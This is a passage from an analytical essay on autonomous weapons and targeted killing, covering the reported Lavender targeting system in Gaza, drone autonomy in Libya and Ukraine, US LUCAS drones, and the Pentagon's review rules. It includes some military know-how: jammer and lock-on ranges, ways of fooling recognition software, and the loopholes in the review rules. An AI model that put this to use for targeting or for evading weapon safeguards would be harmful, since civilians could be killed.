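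Missile defence depends less on a radio link, since the operators often sit on the same ship or near the battery, but remotely piloted drones depend on it completely. However, in the places where states have used these drones most for targeted killing, such as Pakistan's tribal areas, Yemen and Gaza, people on the ground could do little to jam the signal or shoot down the aircraft. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia points out that militants in Gaza have no real air defences, which allows aircraft to watch the territory almost constantly. A crew with a working link and hours of video gains very little from an autonomous weapon.

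It is harder to judge whether the volume of work is a reason to automate targeted killing. An attacker can fire dozens of rockets at once, more than a few operators could assign to interceptors by hand. Lists for targeted killing have usually been short, but each name on them takes a great deal of work. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, report that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to lower costs by requiring fewer personnel. Automating only the decision to fire would save little in targeted killing, because most of the people behind a drone patrol do other work. Using software to monitor the video would save far more.

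Recognising the target is also a problem. A radar can distinguish a rocket from almost everything else in the sky by its speed and path. Such systems still make terrible mistakes, as the airliners in Bode's study show, but they at least look for a physical type. A drone's camera cannot show that a man commands a militia. Analysts infer that from phone records, informants and past events, and the camera can at best confirm that he is the man they meant. The law is also stricter about the individual outside armed conflict. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts a duty under human rights law to individuate the use of force with the scope that the law of war leaves for "categorical killing".

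Militaries have a strong reason to automate the attack itself in missile defence, where warning times are short, salvos are large and sensors can recognise the targets, but little reason to do so for targeted killing in uncontested airspace.

### When the airspace is defended

The comparison changes if the target is a general in a country with modern air defences. A Reaper is slow, so it would be shot down if it tried to circle over his headquarters for eight hours, and jamming might cut its link before that. This is much closer to the conflict Haas and Fischer had in mind, and their argument is more convincing here than in Yemen. O'Connell reports that as early as 2007 a Pentagon official responsible for drones said remote control could not work in combat between aircraft and only a fully autonomous system would.

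An army that wants to kill a particular general has simpler options than an autonomous weapon. If it knows which building he works in, it can send a missile to the coordinates. Autonomy becomes attractive when he keeps moving and the weapon has to find him after losing its communications link, but those conditions also make it harder to identify him correctly. The weapon has to recognise one man with its own sensors, probably at an angle and from some distance, while he may be sitting in a vehicle that looks like twenty others, and nobody can check the match.

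The same weapon would work much better against the general's air defence radars, which emit signals, or against tanks, which have a recognisable shape. An army fighting in jammed airspace has many such targets and good reasons to automate attacks on them. It might later adapt the weapon to hunt commanders. In that case, the army would have adopted the weapon because of jamming, not because of a tradition of targeted killing.

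States with fewer resources may be an exception. Bode cites the scholar Jack McDonald, who argues that only the United States has the satellites, intelligence and staff to kill individuals "from half a planet away". A poorer government or an armed group might see a cheap drone with face recognition as a substitute for the satellite link and trained crew. The attacker would still need to know whom to kill and where to start looking, so the drone would work best against people whose faces and routines are public, such as politicians and journalists. This route from targeted killing to autonomous weapons is speculative, but it is more direct than the American one.

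### Lavender

The closest real case is Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war.

In earlier wars, they said, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it was allowed to kill at home even with civilians present. Officers had to confirm each person's rank, address and movements, and the list had a few dozen names. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. It did not know who most of the junior members were, because it had never tracked them.

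Lavender was supposed to identify militants. According to the officers, programmers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics those people shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, which describes a similar machine, gives examples such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names.

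About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in a little over 200 hours, or about five working weeks.

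An error rate of 10 per cent would mean some 3,700 people wrongly listed at the peak, and the true figure may well have been higher. The sample measured accuracy at the cut-off score the army was using at the time. A senior officer said that they lowered the score on days when targets ran out, and that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team said the training data had also included employees of the Hamas-run interior ministry, which would have made the program more likely to pick out civilians who communicated in similar ways.

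Another program, called the Gospel, marked buildings as targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracked listed men and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The army then bombed them there, usually at night. Software also estimated how many civilians were inside, often wrongly. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. Sometimes the army bombed a home after the man had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there.

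The army denies much of this. In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and require an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

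Outsiders cannot settle the matter. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, in The Conversation, points out that the Guardian's report relied on the same people as Abraham's, so it is not separate confirmation. A later NZ Herald report, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, gives some independent support. Some of those familiar with the army's practices said automation had made it easier to produce large numbers of targets quickly, including low-level militants.

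Some of the contradiction may be only apparent, because the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The army's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the unit's AI centre described such a tool, which finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. That earlier use does not prove how officers used Lavender two years later. Sylvia stresses that the reported facts remain in dispute, but thinks the number of targets makes it unlikely that people thoroughly analysed each one.

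Both sides describe people carrying out the final steps of the process. In Abraham's account, officers authorised the strikes and the air force dropped the bombs. One officer said he had personally approved the bombing of hundreds of homes. The army says that commanders judge whether the expected harm is proportionate and that trained pilots release the weapons.

### Nomination and attack

Lavender was therefore not an autonomous weapon under the American definition or any common one, because it nominated targets and people approved them, however briefly, and carried out the attacks. If the officers' account is right, the army automated selecting people to kill, which used to be most of the work in a targeted killing. People were left with the approval, which took seconds, and the attack, which the air force could already carry out easily.

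The army needed a machine because it was short of staff, a shortage it had created by deciding to target tens of thousands of junior members as well as a few dozen senior commanders. The commander of Unit 8200 had complained in his book that people were a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them, though he also wrote that the decision to attack would remain human. A senior officer recalled that during the war, superiors shouted at his team for more targets. The air force was going through names faster than intelligence staff could supply them, so the army did not need a bomb that chose its own victims.

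The army has reason to keep an officer's 20-second check even if it adds nothing to the decision. Removing the officer would gain the army nothing as long as its aircraft can reach Gaza freely and the communications link works, and the army would lose a person who can be said to have approved the strike. Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that human control depends on how quickly a system offers options compared with how long people need to question them. By that measure, the officers had already lost most of their control without any change to the weapons.

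Automating the attack would require a different machine, which an army could build in two ways. It could load a list of approved people into a loitering munition that would search for their faces or phones. Under the American directive, that weapon might still count as semi-autonomous because an operator had selected everyone on the list, even though a false match would kill someone the operator had not selected. Or the army could load the profile instead and let the munition attack anyone who fitted it. That would be an autonomous weapon carrying out signature strikes, without the officer's 20-second check of each name.

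## Where were autonomous engagements adopted first?

Apart from mines, the earliest autonomous weapons in wide service protected ships from missiles. Air defence batteries on land came next, then munitions that search for and attack radars. Small drones that pick a target with a camera and a cheap computer have appeared only in the last few years. Nearly all of these weapons look for objects rather than people.

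### Ship guns and air defence batteries

The US Navy began fitting the Phalanx gun to its ships in 1980. The gun's radar detects small, fast objects heading for the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires at anything that meets those criteria. Officers in the ship's operations room decide when to switch this mode on. They can also order the gun to hold fire, but they may have only seconds to do so when a missile is approaching, so most of their control comes from deciding when to use automatic mode.

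Crews have misjudged when to put the Phalanx gun in automatic mode. In May 1987 the frigate Stark's Phalanx was in standby when an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. In February 1991 the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when an Iraqi missile approached the nearby battleship Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

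Officers decide more in advance with larger systems. On ships with the Aegis combat system, in service since 1983, officers can write rules about the speed, height and direction of an approaching object. In the most automatic setting, the ship launches missiles at anything that fits the rules unless somebody stops it. The Army's Patriot batteries have a similar automatic mode and another in which an operator must approve each launch. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which is one reason to doubt how much a supervising operator helps.

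### Radar hunters

The Israeli Harpy gave the attacking side a weapon that chooses its own target. It was developed in the 1980s and can circle for up to nine hours, according to an article from The Verge reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook. It needs that time because air defence crews who fear such a weapon switch their radars off, and the Harpy can circle until they switch them on again. If they never do, the attacker benefits almost as much, because its aircraft can fly past a battery that cannot see them.

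Nobody supervises the original Harpy after launch, because it has no link through which an operator could call it off. Its successor, the Harop, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can direct it at targets that do not emit a signal, and can abort the attack. Britain's Brimstone missile changed in a similar way. It entered service in 2005 with a radar that picks out armoured vehicles by itself. For Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force bought a version that can also follow a laser, largely because the rules of engagement there required a person to identify each target. In both cases, the buyers wanted to attack targets that were harder to recognise, so they had a person identify them.

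### Why objects came before people

When the target is equipment, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones mostly means recognising objects, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. The mistakes are also fairly predictable. An anti-tank weapon may attack a large construction vehicle, so a commander can check the area for such vehicles before using the weapon.

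The features that identify military equipment are hard to hide because they come from whatever makes it dangerous. A radar has to transmit to be useful, and an anti-ship missile has to fly toward the ship. A fighter can hide what identifies him more easily, by putting down his rifle and changing his jacket.

The article is more optimistic than most about weapons that attack people. It argues that machines can already recognise uniforms, raised hands and dropped weapons, and that the law protects only soldiers who make their surrender clear. This argument is reasonable for two uniformed armies in open country. The article's own distinction between the two kinds of war implies that the argument is much weaker when fighters dress like civilians, and most targeted killings have taken place in such conflicts.

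Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in the Verge article, explained the difference with the example of a child walking down the street. The child will not be carrying a powerful radar, so a Harpy will not target him, but an image classifier might classify him as a soldier.

The International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats in 2021 that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. The Harpy fits this description better in its targets than in its supervision. The committee wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and believed such a ban would match what armies were already doing.

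### Libya, 2020

By then, newspapers were reporting that autonomous engagements had already taken place. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts published a long report on the Libyan civil war. A few sentences dealt with an offensive in spring 2020, in which the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", which it said included the Kargu-2, had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

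The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. A pilot can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises it for use against vehicles and people.

The panel's wording does not establish that one of these drones chose to attack a person. The "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target. "Programmed to" describes how somebody had set up the weapons, which could still have attacked under a pilot's control. The passage does not identify a victim or a particular attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

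In the Verge article, the panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's retreating forces. In the panel's report, the phrase directly follows a sentence about the Pantsir, a Russian-made air defence system, and seems to refer to losses of those systems.

Experts disagree about what the passage means. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the same fighting. McDonald's reading is safer. The Turkish-backed side was also the side jamming its enemy's drones, so its pilots had less need than most for a weapon that works without a link to its operator, unless the jamming also disrupted their own links.

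Kallenborn also observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. Nobody is likely to establish what happened without the drone's software or its crew's testimony.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals constantly, and this is the main reason software has taken over the last part of a drone's flight. The most common attack drone there is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how this terminal guidance works on such a drone.

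The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target, confirms it and switches on the lock. The drone's computer then keeps the chosen point in view and steers the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's aim towards a weaker part of a tank. The portable jammers that protect valuable vehicles reach about 200 to 300 metres, while the software can lock on from roughly a kilometre, so the drone no longer needs a signal when it enters the jammed area. The software also helps when a hill blocks the radio signal, or when the target is moving and the video reaches the pilot two or three seconds late.

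According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones could often succeed with one or two. Soldiers could learn to use some of these systems in as little as half an hour.

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and equipment manufacturers, not from a controlled trial. They compare the software with an average pilot. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to the same study, so the software helps them much less. A hit means only that the drone strikes the tank or trench, not necessarily a part that matters.

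The equipment is good value even if claims about its performance are greatly exaggerated. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules for $300 per drone. Suppose a $500 drone without a module reaches its target 15 per cent of the time. Each hit then costs about $3,300. With a module and a 75 per cent success rate, each hit costs less than $1,100.

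Later figures are mostly sales claims. In May 2026 Brandon Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said that long-range attack drones carrying its software in Ukraine now hit their targets ten times out of ten, up from one in ten. Newdick (2026) quotes him in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* and says the software accounts for about $1,000 of the cost of an $8,000 drone. Steckler, writing three months later, still relied on the CSIS numbers from 2025.

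Adoption started slowly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By August 2026 many first-person-view drones had some AI, according to Steckler, but most still depended on their pilots' skill. As an alternative to autonomy, growing numbers of drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which defeats jamming and leaves the pilot in full control.

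Like these drones, Ukraine's new interceptor against the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia adopted from Iran, is semi-autonomous. In June 2026 the defence minister announced that the interceptor had carried out 95 per cent of an engagement in Kharkiv region automatically, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). An operator still makes the decision that separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in the American definitions. The Odessa Journal reports that the operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and authorises the attack, and the interceptor does the rest.

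### Swarms and pilots

A swarm, in the full sense, is a group of drones that communicate, divide up the work and adapt together. CSIS found only small experiments of this kind in Ukraine in early 2025. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, who would profit from enthusiasm about swarming, called the state of swarming "overstated".

Ukrainian units have used more modest systems. Firstpost, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes a night mission in 2025 in which three drones flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. In a typical group, one drone scouts and two carry bombs. The operator marks out a zone, orders strikes on targets seen in the scout's video, and can call off the mission. The software decides which bomber goes first, based on distance, battery and remaining bombs. This requires fewer pilots and less time, but the drones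 do not choose what to attack. They also have to communicate with one another, which gives the enemy another signal to jam.

Steckler explains why pilots are still necessary. Vision software recognises familiar types of equipment fairly well, but it is much worse at judging whether a tank is already a wreck, whose side it is on, or whether a man is a fighter. The best recognition models that fit on a small drone perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and models that can reason about a scene are too slow. Smoke, rain and plywood decoys make all of this harder. American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. People also have to retrain the software as the enemy changes its camouflage, and the Institute for the Study of War counted this among the reasons drones with machine vision still needed operators.

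When an autonomous drone misses a tank, the attacker loses only a cheap drone, so an army can tolerate many such errors. The risk of killing its own soldiers or civilians is the reason an army keeps, or should keep, a pilot at the controls.

### Drones that selected their own targets

The great majority of unmanned systems in the war still need at least one human pilot. Steckler concludes that all of them do, but evidence from the Russian side suggests that some no longer need one.

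The earliest case with reported deaths comes from Ukraine. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone company owner, told New Scientist in 2026 that his firm had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the reported death toll at two Russian soldiers.

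The drones sent back no video, so nobody saw the attack. According to AI Directory's summary of the interview, pilots later flew other drones over the area and found the bodies, and the team concluded that its quadcopters had killed the men. Many other things at the front near Bakhmut could have killed them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons of this kind. Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible and specific, and it is a better candidate than Libya for the first autonomous attack on people, but it depends on his word alone, and he sells drones.

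In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described Russia's V2U as a loitering munition that can search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer, according to the Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). A second CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian technicians found that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also flew in groups, apparently staying together by using markings painted on them, which require no radio. In September 2025, Ukrainian media reported that V2Us had injured people at a market, according to the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025). It is unclear what the software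 had identified as the target.

The best documented deaths occurred in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Investigators concluded from the wreckage that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station. Once close, its software was to find the exact point of attack, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times).

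The drone had no antenna, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. Its Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored images of the terrain and the code that listed its target types. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Still, the missing antenna is much stronger evidence of autonomy than anything from Libya, because a pilot cannot fly a drone that cannot receive commands.

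This attack is usually described as "fully autonomous", which may be too strong. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose which part of it to hit. Under the American definitions, that could count as a semi-autonomous weapon with unusually advanced guidance in its final approach. The weapon would be autonomous if the same software would have attacked any propane tank it came across, but the published evidence does not settle this. In either case, Russian operators decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software was searching for propane tanks, and the three victims were close to where the weapon crashed.

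In July 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September a Swedish drone with NATO backing picked its own target and bombed it, within limits that people had drawn on a map.

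### LUCAS over Iran

The United States used a long-range, one-way attack drone in combat for the first time on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran. The drone, LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), is an American copy of the Iranian Shahed and costs about $35,000. Defense News (2026) called it an "autonomous kamikaze drone", and Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) called it "largely autonomous".

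Those labels describe how the drone flies. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* identified two versions in the Pentagon's photographs. One seems to be built for fixed targets that people choose before launch, which makes it in effect a slow, cheap cruise missile. The other has a camera and a satellite link, so a distant operator can redirect it or send it after a moving target. The link makes this version more capable and also gives a person closer control over it. TWZ speculated about a third version that would home in on radars. It would be autonomous in the same way as Harpy, but nobody has shown that it exists.

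The LUCAS drones that attacked Iran flew without an AI pilot, according to Newdick. The Pentagon has not said how many it used or exactly what they hit. In DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'*, a former special operations soldier said the targets were probably strategic sites such as drone factories. On this evidence, the LUCAS drones used in Iran were not autonomous weapons under the directive's definition.

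It may come closer to one. In May 2026 the Pentagon chose Shield AI to install its Hivemind software on LUCAS, so that one operator could direct a swarm, and planned a demonstration for the autumn. The result does not appear to be public as of early December. Hivemind would handle navigation and coordination and keep the mission going through jamming, while the operator would still decide whether to strike. Tseng compared this to launching a cruise missile, where a person decides and the software makes sure the decision takes effect. The comparison fits a strike on a factory better than one on a mobile launcher that has driven away before a swarm with no working link arrives. The Pentagon wants the software for that second situation.

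### Has any targeted killing been autonomous?

No confirmed autonomous engagement has targeted a particular person. The opening strikes on Iran killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, but nothing published connects LUCAS with their deaths. If the quadcopters did kill the men near Bakhmut, the men died because they were in the area. The V2U and the Molniya appear to search for types of target, and there is no evidence that either can search for a particular person.

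The nearest case to an autonomous targeted killing was the shooting of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work, in November 2020. He was driving to his country house east of Tehran when a machine gun mounted on a parked pickup truck shot him dead. His wife, sitting beside him, was unhurt. Iranian officials said the gun had used artificial intelligence and had aimed at his face, which led to reports of a killer robot. The New York Times later reconstructed the attack from interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials. In its account, an Israeli sniper in another country identified Fakhrizadeh on a screen and fired over a satellite link, and software corrected the aim for the signal delay, the car's movement and the gun's recoil.

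Haas and Fischer forecast that autonomous weapons would make targeted killing more common, but there is little evidence yet to test this. Armed forces have had autonomous weapons for more than 40 years, but drones that search for their own targets have been used in combat only since about 2024. Armies have adopted these drones because they can keep operating when jamming cuts the link to their operators. If the account of Fakhrizadeh's death is right, Israel had a good enough link to control the gun remotely in the middle of Iran, so it had no reason to use a gun that selected its own target.

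## What reviews must an autonomous weapon pass before it is fielded?

American policy allows weapons that choose their own targets. A military service that wants one must first get approval from senior officials, lawyers and testers, unless the weapon belongs to an exempt group or the deputy secretary of defence agrees that the need is too urgent to wait.

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square of farmland, searches it for 40 minutes and dives on any enemy armoured vehicle it finds. Before launch, an operator sets the area, the time limit and the types of vehicle to look for. No person chooses the particular vehicle, so the drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The Army wants it for places where jamming will cut the radio link, so the operator often won't be able to call it back.

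### Exemptions

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review, meaning approval by top defence officials, for an autonomous weapon unless its intended use is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles against missiles and other equipment, when the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

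The defensive exemptions cover weapons that armed forces have owned for decades, such as the Phalanx gun. The Army's drone falls outside them because it searches for targets rather than defending something. If the Army put the same camera and software on a gun that guarded a base against incoming drones, with a soldier watching, it could skip the senior review.

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Engineers could therefore fly the search software on an unarmed drone for years before any senior official had to approve it.

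The Army makes the first judgement about whether its drone needs review. The directive calls for officials to document their reasons for treating a weapon as exempt. A departmental working group on autonomous weapons advises them only if they ask. The decision depends largely on how they describe the intended use. If the Army promised that operators would send the drone only after a tank column they had already found, it could treat the drone as semi-autonomous and go ahead without the review. A commander who then let it hunt for any tank in the area would be breaking the directive, but the exemption does not require software that would prevent this.

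### Approval before development and before fielding

If the Army describes the drone accurately, the drone needs approval twice, the first time before formal development. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the department commits to engineering a product that a factory can make. For a smaller programme, it begins after a review of the preliminary design. The Army can therefore do research and build early prototypes before anyone senior has to approve the weapon.

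Three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer. The working group that supports them includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists from across the department, but every member is a government employee or a serving officer.

The three have to verify that the design allows for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither version of the directive makes that standard clear, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues. For the Army's drone, most of the judgment has to come before launch. The commander needs to know what is likely to be driving around in the square and what the drone tends to mistake for a tank. The directive leaves the reviewers to decide whether this is enough. They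 might accept it for a battlefield that civilians have left, but not for a farming district at harvest time, when large, slow machines are in the fields.

They also have to verify that the drone will operate only in the area and during the time its commander intended, and that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The drone needs protection against hacking and tampering, because an enemy who got into the software could use it to attack American vehicles. The Army must present plans for testing the drone and for following the department's AI principles, along with a preliminary legal review.

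The second approval comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons, replaces the research official, and the other two officials decide again. The Army must now show results instead of plans. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, including how to switch functions on and off. Testers must have measured the drone's performance in realistic conditions, with an opponent trying to fool it. The Army must have shown that it can quickly reprogram the drone if it behaves in unintended ways. The Army must also have a way to detect changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the drone fail.

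Fielding covers any operational use, however the department acquired the weapon. A unit that took a dozen prototypes to a war would still need the second approval, even if it called the project a demonstration.

None of this sets a maximum error rate. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would be safe but have no use. But officials who badly wanted the drone could accept one that hit a tractor by mistake once every fifty missions, and they would not have to publish that rate.

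### The waiver, and how many weapons have been reviewed

In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or put an end date on a waiver. Human Rights Watch counts this among the policy's significant loopholes.

The waiver clause covers only the senior approvals and the list of things that the senior officials must verify. It does not mention the directive's separate requirements that the services test their weapons and have lawyers review them. A drone that the Army rushed to a war under a waiver would therefore still need some testing and a legal review, but the three senior officials would not have to look at the results.

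Nobody outside the government seems to know how many weapons have been through senior review. In 2019 a spokesperson said the directive had not yet required one for any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the department had waived the review for those that did. In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A law signed in December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons, so the defence committees may know the number.

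A count of zero could mean that the review deters programmes from developing weapons that would need it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the process "incredibly rigorous", and a programme manager with a deadline has reason to avoid it by keeping an operator in the design. The review would then constrain weapons development without leaving a record of a rejected weapon. But the count could also be zero because the technology was not ready before 2019, or because the services described borderline weapons as semi-autonomous. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so claims that the review has held back American autonomous weapons are plausible but unproven.

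### The legal review

A weapons review determines whether a new weapon can be used lawfully before it is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each of its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Governments do not have to publish their conclusions, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure.

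The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It has nonetheless reviewed new weapons since 1974, three years before the treaty existed, because Pentagon policy requires it. Other treaties and customary law still forbid the United States to use certain weapons, and a review can identify an illegal weapon before the military buys it in large numbers. The directive repeats the review requirement for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

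A reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers. The lawyer also asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and the drone's warhead would be an ordinary anti-tank charge, so the lawyer mostly has to decide whether the drone can tell enemy armoured vehicles from everything else in a field.

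A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that a soldier will aim it. An autonomous drone's software does the aiming, so the lawyer has to rely on the engineers' error rates and needs to know where they measured them. A drone that almost never makes a mistake in a Nevada desert may do much worse among barns and harvesters, so the lawyer can approve it only for certain surroundings.

Passing the review does not make every later attack lawful. It establishes that the drone has lawful uses, and the commander must still judge the likely harm to civilians in one particular square on one particular day. (Who answers for a mistake there is a separate legal question.)

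This check works best for a weapon that stays the same, such as a bomb, but the drone's software changes. If the enemy welds metal cages onto its tanks and the drone stops recognising them, engineers retrain the model on new pictures. Retraining can also change how the model classifies other vehicles, so the drone may start attacking lorries that carry scaffolding because they look like caged tanks. The drone's error rate can also change without any new code if the Army moves it from a desert to a farming district.

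The Department of Defense directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Adding supply trucks to the drone's target list would probably require a new review. Retraining it every week on new pictures of the same tanks might not, but the directive gives no test for deciding which changes are substantial enough.

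The rule on legal review is broader because it covers any "modification" of a weapon, but the directive does not specify whether retraining a model counts as one. Reviewing every retrained model could delay changes that soldiers need within days, but if retraining never required a review, soldiers would be using models that lawyers had not approved.

As a workable compromise, the lawyer could approve a range of surroundings and a maximum error rate. Engineers would rerun a fixed set of tests after each retraining and go back to the lawyer only if the drone exceeded that rate. This would catch known confusions, such as harvesters, but a fixed set of tests cannot include decoys the enemy has not yet invented. The directive also calls for monitoring after fielding, but in this case the monitors would have little to study, because a drone that has lost its link sends back no video of what it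 hit.

### Testing

The Pentagon tests weapons in two ways. Developmental testing, usually run by the people building the weapon, checks whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to war as a test range allows. The directive requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it calls for testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the software does that nobody designed it to do. After later software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.

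It takes many tests to show that mistakes are rare. If the drone makes 300 test attacks without hitting a wrong target, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 error-free attacks. Simulation makes this many tests practical, but the result then depends on how well the simulation copies real fields, weather and decoys. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the war, and an enemy trying to fool the drone will try to create conditions that the tests did not cover.

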